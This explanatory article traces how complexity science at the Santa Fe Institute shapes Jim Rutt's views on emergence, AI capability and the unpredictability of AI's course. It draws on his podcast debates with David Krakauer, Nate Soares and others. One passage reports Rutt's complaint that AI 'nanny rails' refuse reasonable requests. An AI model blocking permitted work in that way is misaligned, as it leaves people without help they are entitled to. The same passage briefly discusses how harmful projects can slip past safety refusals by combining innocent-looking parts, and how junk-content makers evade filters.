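# Jim Rutt on AI: how complexity science shapes his views of capability, unpredictability and risk

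## Who is Jim Rutt, and what did he take from the Santa Fe Institute?

Jim Rutt is a retired American internet executive, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute and the host of The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast on science, technology and society. The Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico, focuses on complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts alone. Rutt arrived there in 2002 and has since used its ideas in arguments about markets, politics and artificial intelligence (AI). He makes most of these arguments aloud, and the record is largely rough podcast transcripts, so his wording is often looser than it would be in a paper.

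### From online services to Santa Fe

Rutt earned a degree in management from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1975. In 1980 he joined The Source, one of the first consumer online services, where he worked on early email and bulletin boards. He may have coined the term "snail mail", which the Krasnow Institute's *Trustees* page credits to him. He then co-founded two companies that sold financial research online, and sold both to the publisher Thomson in 1986. He rejoined Thomson in 1992, ran several of its businesses, and became its first chief technology officer in 1997. Network Solutions, which ran the .com, .net and .org domain names, hired him as chief executive in 1999. VeriSign bought the company a year later, near the top of the dot-com boom, for $17 billion according to the Krasnow Institute or $15 billion according to Virginia Tech. Rutt left business in April 2001.

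Rutt was a researcher in residence at Santa Fe from 2002 to 2004. He later joined its board and, according to his own biography, chaired it from 2009 through 2012. In 2012 he helped start a network to design an alternative social order, which he calls Game B. His podcast began in 2019, and Play Podcasts counted 457 episodes by May 2026. When the California Institute for Machine Consciousness opened in May 2025, Rutt was its chairman, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The institute's researchers ask under what conditions an artificial system could be conscious and how anyone would know, as described in its *Foundational White Paper*. By February 2026 Rutt had become chairman emeritus, as he told the institute's founder, Joscha Bach, in *EP 334 Worldviews*.

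Rutt says his time at Santa Fe changed his mind. In *EP 332 Worldviews* (February 2026), he said that at fourteen he was a "naive Newtonian" who thought that someone who knew the position and motion of every particle could predict the whole future. Complexity science persuaded him that people grossly overestimate how much they know and how far they can steer events. His two main reasons are emergence and deterministic chaos, in which a system follows exact rules but tiny differences in its starting point grow until long-range prediction fails. He had felt something was wrong long before Santa Fe, in a small MIT seminar on macroeconomics with Paul Samuelson, where the formulas for the whole economy seemed to him unconnected to anything individual people did. He now thinks he would have gone into complexity science if it had existed in 1975.

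### What the institute was for

The founders had a similar complaint about the separation of the sciences. As John German recounts in *Conception to birth*, the institute's history of itself, the chemist George Cowan gave a talk in 1956 on what entropy, the tendency of systems towards disorder, might teach about human society. His audience of humanists did not like it. In 1982 Cowan began weekly discussions with senior colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the physicists David Pines and Murray Gell-Mann soon joined. At two workshops in the autumn of 1984, some 60 invited scholars heard the plan for a privately funded centre, without departments, that would bring the tools of physics, computation and biology to social questions. Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the 1985 budget was $83,000. The graduate university that the founders had imagined never opened,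 and the institute became a meeting place for researchers from many fields instead.

David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and the institute's president since 2015, told Rutt in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 10* (2019) that the institute studies networks of adaptive agents, such as neurons in a brain, traders in an economy or the residents of a city. Such a network is usually called a complex adaptive system, which is a complex system whose parts change their behaviour in response to experience. The Santa Fe Institute's *complex adaptive system* glossary entry lists the immune system, corporations and the economy among its examples.

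Adaptation makes complex systems hard for science to explain. The moon has orbited for four billion years without adapting, so one short theory of gravity covers it and everything else with mass. Traders, by contrast, learn from the last crash. Krakauer bases his test for complexity on this difference. The theory of a merely complicated system stays the same however large the system grows, while the theory of a complex system has to grow with it. Rutt had offered a simpler test from the management thinker Dave Snowden, that a complicated thing can in principle be taken apart and put back together and a complex thing cannot. Krakauer objected that this measures the skill of the person doing the work, since he knows people who could not reassemble a toaster, which is not complex.

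### Emergence and downward causation

Emergence occurs when a whole has structures or behaviour that can't be trivially reduced to its parts. A market is a standard example. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) cites both the allocation of goods in a decentralised economy and the flocking of birds as order that arises with nobody in control. Each buyer knows what he wants and what he can pay, and the price results from everyone's trades. Rutt's own metaphor, which he tried out on Krakauer in 2019, is that reductionism studies the dancers and complexity science studies the dance.

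His favourite example is a traffic jam. Cars and trucks run freely along a highway until they reach a hill, where the trucks slow down. The drivers behind them brake, the drivers behind those brake harder, and soon a band of nearly stationary traffic forms that no driver intended. The band persists while individual cars enter at the back and leave at the front. A car inside it has far fewer speeds and manoeuvres available than it had a mile earlier, though its engine hasn't changed.

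That last step is downward causation, the influence of a whole on the behaviour of its parts. Rutt treats it as the main claim of emergence, according to the notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 328 Brendan Graham Dempsey Interviews Jim Rutt on Minimum Viable Metaphysics* (November 2025). He also uses it to test what exists. A traffic jam consists only of interactions among vehicles, but it changes what the vehicles do, so he counts it "as real as a rock". He says the same of money, which he calls a collective hallucination with causal power.

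In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 053* (February 2022), Rutt credits two older scientists with most of his thinking on this subject. From the biophysicist Harold Morowitz he took the idea of pruning rules, which create order by ruling possibilities out. Some are physical laws, such as the Pauli exclusion principle, which gives rise to the periodic table by restricting where electrons can be. Others began as accidents. Early life happened to settle on right-handed sugar molecules, and biology then had no practical way to explore left-handed ones. The computer scientist John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, reached a similar view from artificial worlds: a program can produce something interesting if its constraints are well chosen, but not if it explores every combination.

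### Forty-seven parameters

Rutt came to Santa Fe with two projects, one of which used evolutionary neural networks. A neural network is a web of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them determine its output. Engineers usually train one by calculating which small change in each strength would reduce the error, which works only where the error changes smoothly. Rutt's method copied natural selection and did not need the error to change smoothly. It made many networks, scored them, kept the best, copied those with random changes, and repeated the process. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, Rutt recalled on The Jim Rutt Show that Krakauer had told him in 2002 that the approach would fail because the artificial neurons were far too crude compared with real ones. Rutt had answered that they did solve some problems. Networks then had three or four layers, but later engineers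 made the units even cruder, stacked them much deeper, and got today's language models, so Rutt's hunch about artificial neurons has held up better than Krakauer's doubt.

His other project, building agent-based models of social, political and economic life, went worse. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many simple actors follow rules while the researcher watches for an overall pattern. Rutt had given his models as many as 47 parameters, which are numbers the modeller has to set, such as how many past prices a trader in a market remembers. His new colleagues laughed and told him that a model like that was garbage in, garbage out. They said he could justify about three parameters at most, and that two were better and one was best.

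The arithmetic supports them. If each parameter can take only two values, a model with three parameters has eight possible versions, and one with 47 has about 140 trillion. At least one of those 140 trillion very likely reproduces whatever the modeller hoped to see, so the match is almost no evidence of how the real economy works.

Rutt tells the story partly to admit his own mistake, and partly because large neural networks have since broken the rule on a scale that nobody at Santa Fe had considered, and they work. Krakauer says that adding parameters at first makes a model worse on cases it has not seen, but that it improves again far beyond the point where a statistician would have stopped. He does not conclude that the old advice was wrong, because he sees small models as useful for understanding and enormous ones for prediction. He thinks students of almost any subject may soon need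 a separate class for each.

### A minimum viable metaphysics

Rutt has since tried to state the assumptions behind these ideas in a short essay, *A Minimum Viable Metaphysics*. He looks for the least a person must assume before explaining anything, and settles on three principles. The reality principle is that the universe exists and is large but finite. He admits that nobody can prove this, since a world that appeared five seconds ago, complete with fossils and memories, would look the same. The asymmetry principle is that the universe was not perfectly uniform at or near its origin; a perfectly uniform universe would have stayed frozen. The lawfulness principle is that the world runs in some dependable way, whether or not present-day physics has captured it.

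From these he derives what he calls the principle of emergence: lawful processes, acting on uneven conditions, reliably produce new structures. He sees the history of the universe as a branching tree. Slight differences in density grew into galaxies. Gas clouds inside the galaxies collapsed into stars, and the stars forged the heavy elements that rocky planets and complicated chemistry require. On at least one planet, chemistry led to life (or life arrived from elsewhere), then to nervous systems, languages, institutions and, on one small branch, financial derivatives. Each level depends on the levels below it and needs its own explanations. In the February 2026 interview, Rutt singled out language and science as the great transitions on the human branch. He said that artificial general intelligence, a system about as good as humans across almost all cognitive tasks, might be part of another.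 Nobody aimed at any of these developments, which came about as evolution and culture moved into what the biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, everything within one step of what exists now.

This derivation is loose. Gas released into one corner of a sealed box meets all three commitments: it exists, it starts out unevenly and it obeys laws. Yet it spreads until it fills the box evenly, and then nothing interesting happens. Rutt's fuller wording allows for this by adding "gradients" that keep pushing a system away from equilibrium, as sunlight does for the Earth. But much of the explanation then depends on the gradients, and Krakauer had already criticized theories that rely on them when he spoke to Rutt in 2019. He said that a flow of energy through a system is a precondition of complexity, but that knowing this hardly helps explain the details. The same complaint applies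 to the essay, which gives a reason to expect novelty and some advice on where to look for it, but no way to predict what it will be. Rutt might well accept that, since he thinks people can foresee very little.

### Does emergence explain anything?

Two guests pressed him on the idea in 2026. In *EP 329 Worldviews* (January 2026), Rutt suggested that Krakauer rejects both weak and strong emergence, and Krakauer agreed. Philosophers generally call emergence weak when the behaviour of the whole follows from the rules of the parts, even if only a simulation would reveal it, and strong when no knowledge of the parts would be enough even in principle. Krakauer prefers to ask which concepts are useful at a given level of description. Supply and demand more or less passes this test. So does the finding that an animal's metabolic rate rises with the three-quarters power of its mass, so that an animal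 16 times heavier uses about eight times the energy. Physicists call such accounts effective theories. Krakauer's examples of concepts that fail include phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, and the economist's notion of utility.

He was stricter about downward causation. In 2019 he called it a flawed concept, because a thought that moves a hand already exists as activity in millions of neurons, so nothing passes from a higher level to a lower one. By 2026 he accepted one version of it, which he thinks occurs only in systems that evolved or were engineered. For example, a programmer writes a few lines in a high-level language, and a chain of translations turns them into the states of a vast number of transistors. Living things have evolved to do something similar.

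Rutt returned to the traffic jam, this time with Waymo's driverless taxis in place of human drivers. Nothing in the jam would be alive, but it would still constrain the cars. Krakauer objected that engineers had programmed each taxi to react to the traffic around it, so the agency was still there. Without that agency, he argued, the "constraint" is just a summary of many small interactions, like the average magnetic field physicists use to describe the atoms in a magnet. Rutt pointed out that no engineer had written a routine for that particular jam, then said he wanted to think about it more.

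Krakauer has the stronger argument here, since a Waymo is a poor example of a thing without agency. His restriction doesn't stop Rutt from applying the concept to markets, companies and governments, which are made of agents, but it does damage the tree. If downward causation is the main claim of emergence, then on Krakauer's view the galaxies and stars on the lower branches do not qualify, and a single principle no longer applies to everything from gas clouds to derivatives.

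Bonnitta Roy, a process philosopher who runs an online school, told Rutt in *EP 341 Worldviews* (April 2026) that the word "emergence" means something, but people tend to stop explaining once they have said it. She described a vibrating plate covered in sand. As the frequency rises smoothly, the sand jumps from one distinct pattern to another. She argued that calling the patterns emergent adds little, and that a scientist should look for the underlying continuous quantity and the threshold at which the pattern changes. She suggested that in a traffic jam, the quantity is how evenly the cars accelerate together. One driver gets too close and brakes too hard, the next brakes harder, and past some point the flow breaks down.

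Rutt granted that each case of emergence is different and needs its own account, but he still treated downward causation as the mark of a real one. He argued that if all the chemicals in his body were put into a 55-gallon drum, the drum would not walk down the street and buy a six-pack of beer. Rutt himself quite likely will, and when he does, his molecules have to go with him. Roy answered that the chemicals in an egg and a sperm did, in a sense, once stand up and become Jim Rutt, and that the wish for a beer may itself start in the body's chemistry. Even without Roy's objection, the example shows only that the arrangement of the chemicals matters, which no reductionist denies. It does not settle whether the whole man adds any cause beyond his chemicals arranged in that way.

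Rutt said that nobody has a crisp view of emergence yet, and that the difficulty is to keep it from becoming a magic trick. He took up Roy's suggestion and said he would have to build a simulation to find the mix of trucks, cars and hills at which smooth traffic breaks down. The simulation would give Roy the threshold she was asking for, but it would not answer the question Krakauer had left Rutt with three months earlier, which was whether the jam acts on the cars or is only shorthand for how the cars act on one another.

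## What does he think AI systems can and cannot do?

Rutt thinks that large neural networks have solved problems on which decades of careful theory made little progress, but that they still learn far less from each example than a child does. He argued for both points in a conversation with Krakauer that The Jim Rutt Show released on July 18, 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. Some of the weaknesses they listed have since disappeared, but the argument about learning from few examples has held up better.

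### Where compact theory lost

Rutt twice saw at close range a system trained on examples outperform methods based on theory. One case was protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Chemists had long wanted to calculate the shape from the chain. While he lived in Santa Fe, Rutt advised the supercomputer maker Cray on speeding up related calculations. He told Krakauer on The Jim Rutt Show that people in the field thought a solution was far off, at least until quantum computers arrived. Then AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes from examples worked out in laboratories. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin but, Rutt said, offered "zero theoretical insight".

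The other case was language, where Rutt had been involved with a project to build a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, by adding rule after rule. The parser was among the best of its kind but still bad, because people follow the rules of grammar only loosely. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, later outperformed it with a simple design and a lot of computing power.

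Krakauer's explanation is that some subjects have patterns that nobody can compress into a short formula. Newton's second law is a short equation, but the regularities in human behaviour involve too many variables at once to be written that way. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers has room for them. He said that simulating a society might therefore require deep learning, though simulating a billiard table does not.

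He objected, though, to calling AlphaFold pure induction. Its designers had built in symmetries and conservation laws, and had chosen to describe each protein by the distances between its amino acids. Rutt agreed at once and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on every possible problem, so knowledge of the particular problem helps. Rutt's claim that theory failed is therefore too strong for proteins. Chemists never found a compact theory that solved the whole problem, but much of what they knew went into the network's design.

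### Why more dimensions make the search easier

Rutt also offered an explanation for why such huge networks can be trained at all, a fact that surprised many people who had worked with small ones. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes whatever small changes reduce the network's error. If the error is the height of a landscape and the network's settings are a position on it, each change is a small step downhill. With only two settings, the landscape is like ordinary hilly country, and the program can stop in a small hollow high above the deepest valley because every step from there leads up.

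In 100,000 dimensions, Rutt argued, some direction always points down, and one is enough to keep descending. A flat spot is a hollow only if the ground curves upward in every direction. Suppose each direction independently has an even chance of curving up or down. With two directions, one flat spot in four is a hollow. With 20, it is about one in a million, and with 100,000, it is one in a number about 30,000 digits long. Nearly every flat spot is more like a mountain pass, with a way down on some side. Rutt's intuition is sound, though "always" is an exaggeration because the directions in a real network don't curve independently.

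Rutt treated two problems as one here. He had used evolution on his own networks because gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly, and he offered the extra dimensions as a cure for that. Extra dimensions make dead ends rarer, but they don't make the error change smoothly. Krakauer restated the point as the old worry about dead ends, and added that the biologists Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright had argued over the role of dimensions in evolution in the 1930s and 1940s.

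Rutt thinks evolutionary training may return because it could run on volunteers' home computers, each testing trial networks and sending back their scores. Gradient descent needs thousands of expensive chips in constant contact. The drawback of evolutionary training is that each trial yields only a score, while gradient descent calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the network's error.

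### Prediction and understanding

A good prediction need not come with an explanation. Krakauer thinks physics was lucky because the theory that explained the planets' orbits also predicted them. For complex subjects, one theory may not do both, and he described a way to get from a network that predicts to a theory that explains. The cosmologist Miles Cranmer trains a network whose connections mirror which objects act on which, then removes the connections that matter least. A genetic algorithm then searches for short algebraic formulas that reproduce what remains of the network. Krakauer said that this produced a new law for dark energy. The formula that Cranmer and colleagues published in 2020 concerns dark matter in a simulated universe, but it is a real example of a short equation derived from a large network.

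Rutt had guessed that the networks were too tangled to yield anything so compact. Krakauer also gave him some evidence for this. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules about their neighbours. Researchers showed its patterns to neural networks, which were terrible at recovering the rules. Krakauer said the networks build an enormous description, whereas a person would look for the shortest one. Cranmer's method works partly because a person first decides how the network should mirror the physics.

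Rutt and Krakauer agreed on a comparison between language models and steam engines, which mechanics built before Sadi Carnot and other physicists could explain them. Those explanations became thermodynamics, and Krakauer asked what the equivalent of statistical mechanics will be for language models. Rutt said the conversation was worth having for that idea alone. He also saw a danger in it, since a public that gets useful predictions may decide it no longer needs to pay for explanations.

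### Fifteen games against millions

Rutt's main evidence for the limits of deep learning comes from his hobby of playing military board and computer games. He estimated that he had played about 3,000 sessions across some 200 titles, an average of 15 each, and he can often win an unfamiliar war game. A games company once hired him to improve its computer opponents, and his learning program had to play a single title millions of times before it improved noticeably.

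The comparison makes Rutt look better than it should, because his program started from nothing and used an evolutionary method, which learns little from each game. Rutt started with a rule book and a lifetime's knowledge of roads, hills and ambushes. A fairer opponent today would be a language model that had read the same rule book. Still, unlike his program, Rutt carried what he learned from one game title to the next.

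Krakauer made a similar argument about language. He put the "training set" of a human learner at 1.5 megabytes and that of a large language model at hundreds of gigabytes, about a hundred thousand times as much. He thought this supported Noam Chomsky's view that children must be born with some aptitude for grammar, because they hear too little to learn it from scratch. Rutt replied that Chomsky had left out the constant correction children get from parents and friends, an argument he had heard from John Holland. Krakauer conceded that even a grimace at a wrong word is a signal.

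However, the 1.5 megabytes is an estimate by Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, of how much an adult has retained about a language, most of it the meanings of words. A child hears much more than that. At 10,000 words a day, a child hears about 36 million words in ten years, or about 200 megabytes of plain text. The hundreds of gigabytes are still a thousand times as much, or somewhat more. Rutt's point therefore still holds, though Krakauer's figure overstated the gap by a factor of about a hundred.

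Rutt thinks the networks lack a human ability he calls heuristic induction, which is discovering useful rules of thumb from few examples. His favourite rule of thumb is the one baseball outfielders use to catch a fly ball. The player runs so that the angle of his gaze to the ball stays constant. At a fixed angle, his distance from the ball along the ground is proportional to the ball's height above his eyes, so the distance reaches zero as the ball drops to eye level. He doesn't need to estimate speed, spin or wind, and most players could not state the rule they follow.

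The outfielder is an excellent example of a heuristic but a weaker example of learning from few cases, because professional outfielders have practised thousands of catches. Rutt still held to the idea in January 2026, when he told Krakauer that language models use brute force to simplify an impossibly complicated world, that heuristics do this better, and that a way to induce them from reality might be "the golden road to AGI". He admitted that he had only ever suggested the project to other people. Krakauer, who has been studying puzzles such as Rubik's cube, answered that a physical object can itself supply the heuristic, because its construction rules out most of the moves a solver might otherwise consider.

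In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Santa Fe professor Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues tested something close to what Rutt has in mind. They gave models a few pairs of coloured grids and asked them to find the rule that turned one grid into the other, apply it to a new grid, and state it in words. When the grids came as text, some models matched human accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though many of the stated rules were right. The team concluded that accuracy alone can overstate a model's grasp of an abstraction in text and understate it in images. The models tested are now more than a year old. The difference between accuracy and grasp matters for Rutt's argument because a shortcut that happens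 to fit a few examples won't carry over to the next game.

### Calculators, tools and libraries

Krakauer made his sharpest objection in 2023 by comparing GPT-4 with a pocket calculator. The Hewlett-Packard HP-35 of the 1970s could compute logarithms and exponentials with about one kilobyte of permanent memory, while GPT-4, with perhaps a trillion parameters, struggled to add numbers of more than a few digits. Rutt said this was a perfect argument for cognitive synergy.

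Cognitive synergy is Ben Goertzel's idea that general intelligence can come from combining different kinds of AI method. Goertzel's group wants to connect deep learning, genetic algorithms, symbolic logic and theorem provers through a shared language for uncertain knowledge, so that each can use the others' results. For example, a neural network might recognise the objects in a scene while a simulator calculates where they will fall. Rutt doesn't know whether the group will succeed, but the approach appeals to him partly because it could be cheaper to run. He and Goertzel once estimated that a mainly symbolic system might reach human level on a thousand ordinary processor cores, using less than a megawatt. He expects even a modest AGI built from language models to need gigawatts.

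Krakauer agreed that companies would add calculators to their models and would be foolish not to, but he thought this should lower people's opinion of the models. A person who practises on an abacus can eventually do the sums without it, whereas a model that sends its arithmetic to another program has not learned arithmetic. Rutt had already pointed out that people do sums with pencil and paper and then use the results in their thinking. They were partly answering different questions, since Krakauer wanted to know whether the language model is intelligent and Rutt wanted to know what the model and its tools could do together. Rutt's question is the better one for predicting what AI will do in the world.

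They disagreed more directly about creativity. Krakauer borrowed the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of language models as libraries. He said they were good for looking up established knowledge but not for discovery, which usually comes from people who don't follow the crowd. Rutt called this a very bad metaphor. He said the models were terrible libraries because they made things up, but they were good at quick analysis and synthesis. He had asked an early version of ChatGPT to compare *Moby-Dick* with *Lord Jim* and thought his twelfth-grade English teacher would have given the essay an A minus.

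He had also written a program that uses language models to draft film scripts. In July 2023 he said it produced a first draft as good as a paid Hollywood screenwriter's, with 20 hours of human work instead of 1,000. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*, an interview from March 2024, he rated the scripts at a low journeyman level and halved his estimate of the time needed without the program to 500 hours. He also said the scripts were not very compelling without human involvement.

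In *EP 327* (October 2025), Rutt suggested a harsher description to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He said the models might be "stochastic parrots", which repeat roughly what an average person would have said. Soares asked him to imagine a doctor's note that records a dose of epinephrine and then the result. The doctor can write down the result just by looking at the patient, but predicting the next word of the note, as a model does, requires knowledge of what epinephrine does and whether the dose was large. Predicting a text can therefore take more knowledge than writing it did. This is also a good answer to the library metaphor, because running a library doesn't require predicting what the next book will contain.

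### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Rutt regularly tests how well AI models reason about scientific theory. He told Soares that the two best, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, could work at the level of a middling PhD student if he supervised them and gave proper instructions. He said models had reached that level in August 2025 and had not been close before then.

In 2026, AI performed well above the level of a middling student. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Krakauer could still ask how much of the calculating is done by other software,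 but his contrast with the HP-35 no longer describes what AI can do.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). No library could have supplied that proof, so Krakauer's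 2023 claim that language models are not discovery engines no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

The result fits Rutt's views better. In 2023 he listed theorem provers among the things to combine with neural networks, and here a language model helped to find a proof that separate software could check, though this combination is much looser than Goertzel's. Krakauer's distinction between prediction and understanding also still applies in a new form, because mathematicians can be certain that a 17-million-line proof is correct without knowing why the theorem is true. A 76,000-line version followed within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The shorter version may give people more understanding.

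In 2023 Rutt said that language models would not arrive at relativity as Einstein did, by picturing the world geometrically, because they have no geometry, only correlations between words. He thought they might if engineers connected them to a simulator that could try out curved versions of space and time. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). The mathematics of curved spaces was already in print by 1911, so the system would have read about the geometry that Rutt says it lacks. The harder part would be recognizing that a theory of gravity needed it. The physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval* came with well-defined questions, and the Riemann hypothesis had been an open problem for 167 years,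 so neither result settles whether a model can find a question like Einstein's by itself.

In the March 2024 interview, Rutt estimated that AGI was 10 to 20 years away, arriving between 2034 and 2044, and doubted those who said three to five years. Hassabis now expects it within two to three years, by 2029 at the latest, which is inside the range Rutt doubted. Part of the difference may come from what each would accept as AGI. One of Rutt's favourite tests, from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is whether a robot can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a system could prove theorems for years without passing it.

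In October 2025 Rutt still called himself an LLM skeptic. He told Soares that the models are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through once from input to output, and that they don't go on learning after training or keep long-term memories unless other software does it for them. Soares replied that newer models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, which answers much of the objection, and that people had once used similar arguments to predict that language models would never play decent chess. Rutt would still bet against language models getting all the way on their own, though he "wouldn't bet the house". He thought he could lose that bet because the models have learned to write computer code and reason about science, though nobody designed them to do either. A model good enough at both might find the better architecture that he and Goertzel have been waiting for,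 perhaps one that runs on a thousand processor cores.

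## Why does he think the course of AI cannot be foreseen?

Rutt thinks forecasts of AI fail partly because each invention changes what people can invent next. He takes this idea, the adjacent possible, from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, one of the Santa Fe Institute's first resident faculty members. Rutt read Kauffman's *Origins of Order* in 1998, and he told Kauffman on The Jim Rutt Show that he still used many of its ideas. In October 2025, Rutt opened his essay series Foundations with *The Adjacent Possible: How Everything Evolves*.

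### Possibilities that nobody can list

Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover at one depth and evolved from the lungs of lungfish. In a column carried by the radio station WEKU (2011), he pointed out that once the swim bladder existed, a bacterium could evolve to live only inside it. Natural selection had probably shaped the organ, but it had not selected for the home the organ offered to bacteria. He doubts that any biologist could have listed beforehand all the uses that existing organs might acquire. In Noema's *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, he said that the living world keeps creating possibilities that nobody can deduce in advance, and then expands into them.

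This claim goes beyond ordinary uncertainty. A gambler can give each face of a die a probability because he knows all six, but nobody can assign a probability to an outcome that no one has thought of. Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023), in *Creative evolution in economics*, apply the same reasoning to markets, where the full set of future products can't be listed either.

Kauffman, the economists Roger Koppl and Abigail Devereaux, and others have also written an equation for how fast the possibilities grow. Rutt and Kauffman discussed it in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 227 Stuart Kauffman on the Emergence of Life* (2024). In a common form it reads:

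Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Σ αᵢ · C(Mₜ, i), with i running from 1 to Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of different things that exist at step t, and Mₜ₊₁ is the number one step later. The letter i is the number of things in a combination, and C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from Mₜ. The fraction αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield something new and useful. It shrinks as i grows because most large combinations are useless. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every size of combination.

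The number of possible combinations rises very quickly as items are added. Ten items allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and 20 items allow 1,048,555. Neither this illustration nor the next is Rutt's. Suppose that at each step one item in a hundred leads to something new, one pair in ten thousand does, and each further item in a combination makes success a hundred times rarer. A world that starts with ten things then needs about 190 steps to reach 100 things and about 50 more to reach 1,000. Two steps later, the count exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

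No real economy can do that, since people need time and materials to try things out. Kauffman is interested in the long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. In *The “adjacent possible”*, a recorded talk, he uses the theory to explain bursts of novelty from the Cambrian explosion to modern computing. The timing of the rise depends heavily on the success rate for single items, which nobody can measure well. If that rate is 2% instead of 1%, with the other rates adjusted to match, the world reaches 1,000 things in about 90 steps instead of 240. A forecaster with the right equation could therefore still be badly wrong about the date, and couldn't use the equation to predict what the new things will be.

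### From the Intel 4004 to ChatGPT

Rutt's example from computing is the Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 231* (March 2024), he said it was less powerful than the chip in the cheapest $10 watch, and asked whether anyone could have looked at it and predicted ChatGPT fifty years later. He thought not. (He dated the chip to 1972, but Intel released it in November 1971.)

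People did foresee some of AI's course. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would often pass for a person in a five-minute typed conversation, and in 1965 Gordon Moore described the steady doubling of components on a chip. The steps in between were much harder to foresee. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and the chips turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, much as the lungs of early fish turned out to be useful for buoyancy. Millions of people wrote web pages for one another, and those pages became training data. Rutt's example is therefore good evidence that nobody could have predicted the steps, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted the outcome.

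Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Rutt gives them some credit for trying. But a harmful project can combine materials, methods and information that look innocent separately, and there are too many combinations for anyone to list. So he expects a constant battle that the companies will sometimes lose. He also complains that their "nanny rails" block reasonable requests. His argument about combinations is stronger against a fixed list of forbidden topics than against safeguards that learn from examples or watch for suspicious patterns of use, since these don't need a complete list.

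AI models also interact with other software and with each other. Rutt told Soares in October 2025 that he follows three trends in AI: cheaper hardware, better models, and what he calls orchestration, the ordinary software that connects models to a task. For example, a company might have a second model check the first model's answer before anyone acts on it. He thought orchestration was improving fastest. He also expects people to use personal AI assistants to filter what they read, while the makers of junk content use AI to get past the filters. Each side will adapt to the other, so testing either side's model alone would reveal little about the contest.

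### Do the models themselves show emergence?

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Rutt said people were surprised when OpenAI made its models almost ten times larger and the result, GPT-3.5, could suddenly summarize and rewrite documents well. Size wasn't the only change, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human feedback. But many researchers had noticed similar jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters could hardly do short sums, but scores rose sharply once the models reached that size.

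A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford asked in a paper title whether such abilities were a mirage, and argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model is given sums with five-digit answers and earns credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get about 3% of the answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%. The score jumps even if accuracy per digit improves steadily. Someone tracking single digits could have predicted the jump, but a user who needs the whole answer would still find the model useless one year and useful the next.

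In their 2025 paper *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a system shows emergence when a few high-level variables can replace an enormous number of low-level ones, as temperature and pressure replace the positions of countless molecules in a gas. A test score, however surprising, can't establish this by itself; researchers have to find out how the model organizes what it has learned. The paper also separates emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which it associates with doing more with less. A model that needed vast resources for each new capability could keep adding them without becoming intelligent in that sense.

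Rutt said in October 2025 that nobody yet knew whether language models had any "higher order emergence" worth worrying about. He told Soares that history contains both a tree of causality, in which particles push one another about, and a tree of emergence, in which new structures appear, and that any full account has to fit both. Soares answered that people often say "emergence" when they don't understand something, as alchemists might have spoken of the emergent properties of metals before anyone knew chemistry. He would rather ask how deep a model's skills are and how far they carry over to new problems, which is the more useful question for a forecaster. Rutt's argument that AI is unpredictable doesn't depend on emergence inside the model, because the adjacent possible outside it is already too large to list.

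### Fast and slow takeoff

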